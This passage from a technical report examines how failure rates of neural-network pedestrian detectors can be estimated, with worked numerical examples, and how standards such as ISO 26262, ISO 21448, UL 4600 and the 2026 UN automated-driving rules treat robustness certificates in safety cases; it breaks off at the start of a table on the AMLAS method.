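The operational profile is the distribution of inputs in use. Unlike the operational design domain, it includes how often each condition occurs. Two shuttles with the same domain can have very different profiles if one serves a school and the other an industrial estate.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the failure rate as the probability of misclassification per input:

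λ = Σ Op(x) × (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0).

Here Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and the sum covers all possible inputs. If a detector gets 1% of daytime inputs and 10% of night-time inputs wrong, its failure rate is 1.9% when a tenth of the inputs come at night and 5.5% when half of them do. Developers often collect about as many examples of rare classes as of common ones, so accuracy on their test set can be a poor guide to the failure rate in use.

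Estimating λ takes a representative sample of inputs, not the complete list that Khlaaf and Ryan said nobody could make.

### How common are failures inside a ball?

A verifier checks whether a norm ball contains any failure. Calculating a failure rate requires the share of inputs in the ball on which the network fails, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Probabilistic robustness is the remaining share, on which the network gives the right output.

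The two-pixel network from the second section shows the difference. The L∞ ball of radius 5 around its original input, (16, 12), contains 11 × 11 = 121 images with whole-number values. The network is wrong on the 11 images whose second pixel is 7 and right on all the others. A verifier would report that the network is not robust, while its probabilistic robustness is 110/121, or 91%, if all the images are equally likely. With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, the second pixel falls to 7 or below only about 1.2% of the time. The result depends on how inputs are distributed inside the ball, which the norm does not specify.

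In a real network, failures may be too rare to find by trying random images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a method called adaptive multilevel splitting:

1. Draw random images from the ball and calculate how strongly the network prefers the correct label on each.
2. Keep the tenth of the images with the weakest preference, and generate new images that are at least as close to failure.
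3. Repeat until the network gets some of the images wrong.

Each round keeps about one image in ten, so reaching a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 12 rounds. With 1,000 images per round, that is roughly 12,000 runs of the network instead of trillions.

Dong and colleagues estimated a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ inside a ball around one handwritten digit, where a verifier could not prove robustness. This estimate means little outside the calculation because it assumes that every input in the ball is equally likely, and the chance that this assumption is wrong is far greater than 10⁻¹⁹.

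Yi Zhang and colleagues compared ways to train networks for this property in PRBench, a 2025 benchmark. They found that adversarial training tends to improve robustness to random changes as well as to attacks, while methods aimed only at random changes keep higher accuracy on unaltered images. In a 2025 guide to probabilistic robustness, Xingyu Zhao still listed its use in system-level safety claims as an open research question.

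### The cell model

Zhao and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, like the squares on graph paper, and calculate the failure rate in four steps:

1. Choose the cell size. Every input in a cell must have the same correct label, so a cell has to be smaller than the distance between the closest inputs with different labels. This step relies on the separation between classes from the first section, known as r-separation.
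2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i, from recorded data.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the network's error rate in the cell, by running it on random inputs from the cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Here is an example with only three cells:

| Cell | Probability | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
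| B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.0021 |

Only 1% of inputs fall in cell C, but they account for 95% of the failure rate. Even a proof that the network never fails in cells A and B would lower the total by only 5%.

Both numbers for each cell are estimates, so the total needs a margin. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of λ is

V(λ) = Σ [λᵢ² V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ) V(λᵢ)],

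and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is λ + 1.96 √V(λ). Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 recorded inputs fell in cell C, and that the network failed on 20 out of 100 random inputs from it. The upper bound is then about 0.0036 (leaving out the much smaller uncertainty from cells A and B). About 70% of the variance comes from not knowing how often cell C occurs, so the developer would gain more from recording more driving than from testing robustness further.

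Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is hard to justify. The cell probabilities cannot be strictly independent, because they must add up to 1. The estimated error rates may also be wrong in the same direction, for example if the random test inputs have less glare than real ones. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

When there are too many cells to test, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most probable ones until they cover, say, 99% of use. The developer then assigns the remaining cells either the worst possible error rate, 1, or the average of the tested cells. In the example, this procedure would leave cell C untested. The worst-case assumption gives a failure rate of 0.0101, about five times too high, and the average gives 0.0001, about 21 times too low. The developer could defend only the worst-case assumption in a safety case,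 and it can never support a failure rate below the untested share of 1%.

### A trial with 62,500 cells

Zhao and colleagues tried the model on a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which every input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The two classes could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. At 0.04 seconds per cell, testing them all takes about 42 minutes.

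The model gave a failure rate of 0.0049, but the network's error rate on the test data was 0.018. (The published upper bound, 0.004899, fits the formula only if the values listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.0088.)

Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap between their estimate and the test error as a sign that the network is robust, and describe their estimate as a middle point that represents reliability. This is hard to accept because they assume that the data come from the operational profile, in which case the test error is already a direct estimate of the failure rate and the two figures should roughly agree. Instead, their estimate is almost four times lower, and underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. On a second dataset with sparse data, their estimate was almost ten times lower than the test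 error (0.0083 against 0.080). On a third with dense data, the gap was much smaller (0.0052 against 0.0079).

The treatment of empty cells may explain much of this. If a cell contains no recorded data, nobody knows its correct label, so the model uses the network's most common prediction there. An empty cell that the network gets entirely wrong therefore counts as error-free. With two classes, the estimated error rate of an empty cell can never exceed one half. More data leave fewer cells empty, which fits the smaller gap on the dense dataset.

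The estimate of the operational profile may add to the error. It uses kernel density estimation, which spreads probability around each recorded point and sums the results. The bandwidth, which sets how far the probability spreads, was 0.2, or 50 times the side of a cell. Spreading it that far moves probability away from the crowded area around the class boundary, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

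The cell size is uncertain too. Zhao and colleagues estimate it from the distance between the closest two recorded points with different labels, which new data can only reduce. They suggest monitoring this distance during operation and dividing the space again if it changes much. For the shuttle, the cells could become very small, because consecutive video frames with different correct outputs can be almost identical.

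### Images and robots

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. With 250 divisions per value, a greyscale image of three pixels has 15.6 million cells. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the number of cells has about 361,000 digits. With only two divisions per value, dark and bright, it would still have about 45,000 digits. No fleet could record data in more than a tiny fraction of these cells.

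Dong and colleagues therefore changed the method for images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (8 or 16 in their experiments) and then reconstructs it. They estimated the operational profile from the compressed data, put a norm ball around each reconstructed image, tested a random sample of the balls and took the weighted average of the error rates:

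λ ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated probability of ball i. These are their results for handwritten digits and for the small CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Dataset and training | Error on test images | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

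For CIFAR-10, the better network differs between the two columns. The method tests random changes of up to 0.1 in every value, equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of about 15 brightness levels, several times the camera noise of 2 levels in the earlier examples. If the images in use look like the unaltered test images, the ordinary network makes about half as many mistakes as the other, and a developer who trusted the estimated failure rate would pick the worse network.

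The estimates also depend heavily on how the method is set up. The earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for a digit network with ordinary training, 77 times the later figure. It is probably the same network, because the two papers report the same training and test errors. The set-ups differed mainly in how the researchers chose the regions and weighted the results. An assessor could not rely on either number without knowing which set-up matches real use.

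Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots, both with YOLOv3 object detectors. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a water tank, including a pipe and a docking cage. The other was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training made both detectors less accurate, as measured by average precision on test images:

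| Robot and object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, average of six objects | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Underwater, docking cage | 91.1% | 71.5% |
| Wheeled, average of five signs | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Wheeled, one-way sign | 99.0% | 52.0% |

Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training still lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. For the wheeled robot, they warn that the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness. They describe reliability as generalisability times robustness, so a network must be right on new inputs and stable around them. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a developer could not calculate reliability from it.

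They removed the underwater images that showed more than one kind of object, so that each image had a single correct label. Doing the same with images of a busy street would remove most of the frames that matter. Their failure rate covers only whether the detector names an object correctly. They leave object position, detection timing and tracking to future work, although the shuttle's safety case needs all of these. The permitted failure rate comes from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

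### Counting failures directly

A developer can estimate a failure rate without cells or norm balls by drawing inputs from real use and checking the outputs. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, this chance falls to 5% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

About 30,000 failure-free inputs support the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This confidence means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, the network would pass such a test at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. If the network makes one error during the test, the developer needs about 47,000 inputs in total for the same claim.

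Such a test automatically includes rain, glare and dirty lenses as often as they occur. It requires people to label or check every input, but the cell model also needs labels. Without them, it uses the network's own answers instead.

Direct testing becomes impractical for very low failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues give 1 death in 10 billion miles as an example of a likely safety target for automated vehicles. To support that target from driving alone, a fleet would have to cover about 30 billion miles without a death. The vehicle and its surroundings would also have to stay essentially the same, because retraining the network or moving to another city can change the failure rate.

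The sum Σ Opᵢ λᵢ is still useful for this kind of testing, and needs no robustness result, if the developer replaces the tiny cells with large groups, such as dry days, wet days and wet evenings. The inputs in a group can have different correct labels, because people label each one. If wet evenings correspond to cell C in the example, the developer can collect extra test inputs from that group and weight the result by 0.01.

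### Seventeen minutes of video

At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in about 17 minutes. Running for 17 minutes without an error does not show that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 inputs, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the detector recognises a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably recognise the same pedestrian in the next.

Suppose each pedestrian is in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, and the detector either recognises a pedestrian in all 90 or misses them in all 90. Even if a new pedestrian appears as soon as the last one leaves, 17 minutes of video contain only 340 independent tests. Without a failure, these support an error rate below about 1 in 114, not 1 in 10,000. If errors in the 90 frames are only partly linked, with a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics gives

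30,600 / (1 + 89 × 0.5) ≈ 670

effective tests, which is still about 45 times fewer than the number of frames.

Dong and colleagues deal with this by counting one input per object, the frame in which it first becomes large enough to recognise. If the shuttle meets a new pedestrian every minute, it collects 30,000 such inputs in 500 hours of driving. That is a realistic amount of testing for one vehicle type, but the inputs are still not fully independent, because pedestrians on the same wet evening share the same light and weather.

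A failure rate per frame also doesn't show how the failures are grouped. In 900,000 frames, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 90 misses. These could be 90 single frames with different pedestrians, or one pedestrian whom the detector misses for three seconds while the shuttle travels 33 m at 40 km/h. The second is far more dangerous, so the safety case needs a rate of dangerous sequences, such as missing a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second.

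### Robustness as prior evidence

Zhao, Salako and colleagues offer a way to combine operational testing with earlier evidence. The developer states how confident they are, before the test, that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. If θ is the prior confidence and n inputs produce no failures, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

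θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the developer is 80% confident that the detector fails on at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, and wants 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000. About 17,300 failure-free inputs are then enough. With a prior confidence of 50%, it takes about 32,700, slightly more than the test without any prior evidence. (The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, so this comparison is only rough.)

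Zhao, Salako and colleagues mention formal verification of neural networks as one possible source of prior confidence. This may be the most natural place for a robustness result in a probabilistic safety case, but somebody would have to justify the 80%. They suggest using the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks. For robustness certificates, that means comparing the certified accuracy of many networks with their failure rates in use. Confirming a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for just one network takes about 300,000 independent failure-free inputs. The results for fog and low contrast in the fourth section also give little reason to expect a strong connection between certified accuracy and failure rates.

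### The failure rate under attack

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023) argue in *Safety-critical computer vision* that dust, lens flare and failing components can cause the same kinds of errors as an attack, so the failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the rate in bad but ordinary conditions. They compare this rate with the limits for safety integrity levels, which are grades of reliability for safety equipment, and conclude that every version of the ResNet classifier they tested is far from meeting them.

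The argument does not establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may be true. The actual failure rate can be below the limit even when an upper bound on it is above the limit. The failure rate under attack may not be an upper bound at all, because fog and mud change an image far more than the attacks did.

Another problem is that Meyers and colleagues divide the number of errors by the time the network takes to classify the images, when the relevant time for the shuttle is the time spent driving. By their measure, a network that gets 10 images wrong in one second of computing has 10 failures per second. On a computer that is ten times slower, the same 10 errors give only 1 failure per second, although the network is no safer.

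### A guarantee for a monitored network

Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees because nobody can foresee everything in a network's surroundings. The guarantee they propose has the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

for example at least 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They aim to provide it for a network together with a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether to trust each output. The monitor groups recorded inputs by the features the network has computed from them, and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new input if it falls in a box where the network was right on the recorded inputs, and rejects it if the network was wrong there.

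The guarantee has two parts: a limit on the error rate inside each box, and a limit on how often the monitor misjudges whether an input belongs in these boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the method of combining these limits to future work. They also point out that a monitor can make any network safe by rejecting every input, so the developer has to report how often the monitor gives a warning.

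For a rough estimate of the data this guarantee might need, suppose there are 1,000 boxes and the developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in all of them at once. A simple way is to require 99.995% confidence for each box, which takes about 9,900 independent failure-free inputs per box, or 9.9 million in total. Testing the network as a whole to the same error rate takes only about 3,000. The guarantee for every box is much stronger, because a low average error rate can hide a high one on a rare but dangerous group of inputs.

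The detector's average failure rate can also be misleading when the developer combines it with the failure rates of other components. Bensalem and colleagues recommend a single overall rate only if perception failures are unrelated to other failures. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and the detector reports a pedestrian too late in 1% of cases in rain and 0.1% in dry weather. Suppose the stopping distance is also longer than planned in 10% of cases in rain and 0.1% in dry weather. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a probability of about 0.00002 that both happen together. The true probability is about 0.0001, roughly five times as high, because rain makes both more likely.

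## What do standards and regulators ask for?

None of the main safety standards for cars and robots sets a norm, a radius or a minimum certified accuracy for a perception network. Neither do the UN rules for driverless vehicles that governments adopted in June 2026. A developer can submit a robustness certificate under most of these documents, but has to explain what the certificate is evidence for.

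ISO issues most of the standards. It sells the full texts and offers only abstracts and opening pages for free, so most public information about the detailed requirements comes from secondary accounts by engineers who use the standards.

### Standards for road vehicles

The numerical limits in ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) apply to hardware. At the highest of its four safety levels, random hardware faults must cause fewer than one violation of a safety goal per 100 million hours. A robustness certificate doesn't help show that a system meets this limit, because the certificate holds only if the hardware works.

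The standard grades software methods by how strongly it recommends them. According to secondary accounts, it recommends formal verification at the two highest levels but does not require it. A robustness proof is a form of formal verification, so a developer could submit one under this recommendation. Some of the other software checks are poorly suited to networks. Test coverage, for example, measures how much of the program the tests have run, but a network carries out nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can give almost full coverage.

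ISO 26262 also has rules for software tools, which would include the verifier. The developer has to judge whether a bug in the tool could leave an error undetected, and how likely somebody is to notice the tool's mistake. If a verifier wrongly reports "robust", probably nobody will notice unless a second tool checks the result. A verifier without that second check needs strong evidence that it works, and the sabotaged networks that Szász and colleagues built would be a good test.

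ISO 21448 (2022) is closer to the shuttle's problem, because it covers danger from a system that works as designed. The developer must choose and defend an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate for some type of accident, and use it to work out how much testing is enough. The standard does not set the number. According to secondary accounts, one annex works through an example about emergency brakes that activate without cause.

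The standard distinguishes known scenarios from unknown ones, and aims to make the dangerous ones in both groups rare enough. A robustness proof covers images that nobody has seen, but these are only slightly altered versions of stored photographs. The proof therefore gives little evidence about unknown scenarios, which might include a pedestrian carrying a large mirror across the road.

ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. The developer derives requirements on the AI component from a safety requirement on the vehicle, then refines them using a list of safety-related properties. These include robustness and, according to secondary accounts, generalisation to new inputs and explainability.

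For the shuttle, a robustness requirement might be that the estimated position of a pedestrian moves by at most 15 cm when the brightness changes by up to 20%. The developer has to justify both numbers. A norm-bounded certificate would satisfy this requirement only if the ball contained all of the brightness changes, and the usual balls are too small. ("PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional type of document that ISO has to convert or withdraw after at most six years.)

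The American standards organisation UL published the third edition of UL 4600, its standard for safety cases, in 2023. The standard requires a safety case to address every topic in its long lists, or explain why a topic doesn't apply, and to undergo independent assessment. It sets no minimum level of vehicle performance and lets the developer choose how to build the argument, for example with AMLAS, a published method for machine-learning components. A robustness certificate could support a claim about the detector, but the assessor would still expect an answer on every other listed topic.

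### Standards for neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, which is far broader than robustness within a norm ball. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report that sets no requirements and classifies assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical.

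Part 2 (2023) is about formal methods. Secondary accounts list four kinds of property that a developer might try to prove:

- Stability means that the output stays the same, or within a tolerance, throughout a chosen set of inputs. Local robustness is an example.
- Sensitivity is about how much the output changes when the inputs vary.
- Relevance is about which inputs influence the output. A pedestrian detector should respond to the pedestrian and not to the wall behind.
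- Reachability is about where a system can end up after several steps, as in the proofs that an aircraft stays on the runway.

The developer chooses the set of inputs, so a proof over camera angles would fit the standard as well as one over a norm ball. The standard helps the developer choose a method and document the result properly, but following it doesn't make the result relevant to pedestrian safety. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in preparation when Part 2 appeared.

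### Rules for robots

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. A network that stops an industrial arm when a person enters the work area performs a safety function. If such a network has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must take part in the approval, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network whose weights stay fixed after installation.

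The regulation also requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. A certificate of robustness to norm-bounded attacks could serve as evidence for this requirement, but it is less relevant because such attacks are less foreseeable than simpler ones. Someone in the factory is more likely to cover the camera than to make a separate small change to every pixel.

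The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, uses performance levels to grade the reliability of safety functions. At level d, a common requirement for robots, dangerous failures must occur less than once in a million hours. A camera at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour, so a network that gets one frame in 10,000 wrong makes about 11 errors an hour. These errors don't automatically violate level d, because engineers calculate the dangerous failure rate from failures of components and circuits. A camera system could therefore formally meet level d and still fail to detect people.

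*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), which covers all industries, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They aren't enough for the second, but developers can identify suitable properties and methods to make up the difference. For the third, nobody yet knows how to make up the difference. A large pedestrian detector would not belong in the first class.

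The report also discusses the risk factors of AI systems, including the degree of automation, transparency, changing environments, resilience to malicious inputs, hardware and the maturity of the technology. Norm-bounded robustness falls mostly under resilience to malicious inputs, while rain and dusk fall under changing environments. This separation is sensible because robustness against attacks carries over poorly to fog. ISO and IEC have since drafted a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn such guidance into requirements.

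### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted global rules for automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts with largely the same technical content. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 as a Global Technical Regulation. It is now GTR No. 26, and the other text, document 2026/137, is UN Regulation No. 185.

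A UN Regulation is binding in the countries that apply it (such as Japan, South Korea and the EU members), and they recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary from before the vote. A Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a different group, which includes the United States, China and Canada, and each of these countries has to decide whether to turn it into national law.

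Under the official notification by the United Nations (2026), Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement behind it object. The notification is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. The expected date agrees with a UN official's forecast in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The same article reports that the agreement has 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation. The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date, because it has legal force only where a country adopts it.

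#### How safe is safe enough?

According to Inside Global Tech, the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also be free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no single performance figure.

The developer has to work out what this means for the detector. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 20 m ahead of the shuttle, which is travelling at 40 km/h. A careful driver who reacts within one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after 19.9 m. If the shuttle can brake at only 5 m/s² because passengers may be standing, it needs 12.3 m to stop. That leaves 7.7 m, or about 0.7 seconds, to detect the pedestrian and start braking. The detector has at most 20 frames in that time, some of which the planning software and brakes also need. The developer can test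 whether the detector meets this target, but cannot derive a pixel radius from it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles and comes closer to a pass mark. It suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers can use another measure if they can justify it. To support that figure at 95% confidence from driving alone, a fleet would have to drive for about 30 million hours without a death. The limit applies to the whole vehicle and does not specify how often the detector may be wrong.

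#### Management, testing and the safety case

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's processes, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this to the forum in March 2026, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The first requirement is a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for developing the vehicle and keeping it safe. This system is subject to audit, according to Connected Automated Driving's account of the January draft. For a perception network, an auditor might ask who decides that a retrained version is ready and what happens when its certified accuracy suddenly drops.

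The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence. Under the Global Technical Regulation, who reviews it depends on the country. Under Regulation No. 185, the national approval authority reviews it, and other countries accept the approval. The first authority's opinion of a robustness certificate could therefore decide whether the vehicle can be sold in dozens of countries.

Manufacturers also have to show that their test methods, including simulation, track tests and public-road tests, are credible. An amendment proposed in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would make them document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The same kind of documentation would suit a neural network verifier, even though a verifier is not a traffic simulator. The documentation would list the network version, the norm and radius, the preprocessing, the arithmetic, and the images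 on which the verifier ran out of time.

#### Monitoring after approval

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use and report serious events to the authorities. The June amendment also requires images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, which would be 420 frames at 30 frames per second. If the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian, engineers could check whether any of those frames lay inside a certified ball. After many such events, they would have data on whether the certificates cover any of the failures that matter.

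Regulators want measurements that give a warning before a crash. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of some of these on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. A developer who wants to use certified accuracy as a warning sign should have to produce similar figures for it.

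#### Unfinished rules

GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper on inconsistencies within Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no matching assessment provision. Two authorities could therefore reasonably disagree about how much to trust a certificate. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the draft guidance document explains safety case structure and simulation credibility, but the guidance creates no new obligations.

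Japan has proposed looking at end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a system may have no pedestrian detector whose output a developer could certify. The developer would then have to prove properties of the steering and braking outputs, for which the correct answer is harder to define.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that a country that cannot adopt the regulation must say why in writing. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

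### Where a robustness certificate fits

Suppose the shuttle's developer can prove, for 8,000 of 10,000 test images, that the detector still reports the pedestrian when no pixel changes by more than 4 brightness levels. The certificate could go in several places:

| Document | Possible place for the certificate | What the developer still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Formal verification of software | The verifier works, and hardware faults are rare or harmless enough |
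| ISO 21448 | Tests of the detector under a disturbance that fits inside the ball | Glare, rain and unknown scenarios rarely lead to harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence for a robustness requirement | The radius follows from a hazard, and the network has the other required properties |
| UL 4600 | Evidence for a claim about the detector | The safety case answers the other listed topics |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A proof of stability | The chosen set of inputs matters in use |
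| EU Machinery Regulation (for a robot) | Evidence that the control system withstands outside influences | It also withstands more likely attacks and ordinary disturbances |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Supporting evidence in the safety case | The whole vehicle is as safe as a competent and careful driver |

The certificate may be most useful for managing software updates. A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh verification and validation. Retraining therefore voids a certificate for the old weights, but the certificate remains valid after a camera software update that changes no pixel by more than 4 levels. In that case, the developer would have to rerun the detector on only the 2,000 uncertified images to check whether it still finds the pedestrians in the old test set.

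The Netherlands has proposed going further, with an audited AI management system covering data, development, testing and model changes, so that model updates would not each need a new approval. If regulators accept this, the manufacturer could make certified accuracy one of its own release checks, and no regulator would have to choose a radius.

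## How do safety arguments handle the omitted conditions?

The usual robustness certificates don't cover rain at night, low sun, dirty lenses or late frames, and the shuttle will encounter all of them. Safety engineers usually start from a crash they want to prevent and work back to the perception errors that could cause it. For each condition that makes those errors more likely, they can keep the vehicle out of it, test the detector in it, use a monitor to detect it, or add a sensor that works better in it. Norm-bounded robustness results provide very little of the evidence for these arguments.

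### From a crash to a perception requirement

Salay and colleagues found a gap in earlier safety cases. One template they discuss gives two sample claims: that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the 87% affects the crash rate. Their own template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), supplies the missing steps. For the shuttle, they might look like this:

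1. Choose a scenario in which a wrong action by the vehicle leads to a crash. Here, a pedestrian steps onto the road 20 m ahead.
2. Work out which sequences of perception errors would cause the wrong action. At 40 km/h, the shuttle has about 0.7 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking, so missing the pedestrian in 15 consecutive frames (half a second) may be too much.
3. List the conditions that make such a sequence more likely, such as rain, darkness or dark clothing, and estimate how often each occurs in the scenario.
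4. Work out how often the detector may make the error in a single frame under each condition.

The risk from the scenario is then

P(scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error sequence).

The developer can cautiously set the last factor to 1. The middle factor is a sum over the conditions, shown here with invented numbers:

| Condition | Share of step-outs | Chance of a dangerous miss | Contribution |
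|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Wet day | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.000075 |
| Dry night | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Wet night | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.00125 |

If a pedestrian steps out this close once every 100 hours of driving, the shuttle makes a dangerous miss about once every 80,000 hours, and four-fifths of those misses happen on wet nights. Even if only one in ten misses were fatal, there would be about one death per 800,000 hours. The EU's indicative limit is one per ten million hours.

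How a single-frame error rate carries over to a sequence depends on what causes the errors. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 15 in a row is about 3 in 100 billion. If dark coats cause the misses, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in all 15, so the chance is close to 20%. Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction for a car that waits to turn left and misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, and errors caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface as linked. Independence is a fair assumption for falling raindrops, but a drop on the lens can affect many frames in a row.

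The left turn also shows why limiting the error in each frame may not be enough. Suppose every position estimate meets the shuttle's requirement of being within 50 cm of the truth. If one estimate is 50 cm too near and the next, a tenth of a second later, is 50 cm too far, a speed calculated from the two is wrong by 10 m/s. Estimating the speed over a full second reduces this error to 1 m/s, so the requirement on the detector depends on how the rest of the software uses its output.

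ISCaP ends with a separate test score for each scenario, condition and type of error. The score m is the share of N test frames with the dangerous error, and harmless errors don't count. (The printed formula counts the frames without the error, but the later steps work only if m counts those with it.) The upper limit is

m + z √(m(1 − m)/N),

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. Salay and colleagues say that the normal approximation behind this formula can be used for more than 30 frames, but it fails for good detectors. One that makes no dangerous error in 31 frames would get an upper limit of zero, while an exact calculation gives about 16%.

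A safety case needs a separate claim for scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the limit for everything else on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human drivers apply to automated ones. This assumption is weak because an automated vehicle may crash in ways that people rarely do, for example after braking hard for a shadow.

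A norm-bounded certificate has no obvious place in this calculation. It would matter only if it changed the estimated miss rate in one of the rows, and the row that contributes most to the risk has the images that differ most from the certified ones. ISCaP makes retraining easier to manage because its structure depends on the perception task, not on the particular network. After retraining, the developer mainly has to recheck the frame-level scores.

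### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, organises the evidence about the network itself. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages, each with a template argument for the developer to fill in. For a car that must stop when a pedestrian is on a crossing, the stages might look like this:

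| Stage | What the developer does | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the network's role, its surroundings and the hazards | The detector reports pedestrians, and the planning software brakes for them |
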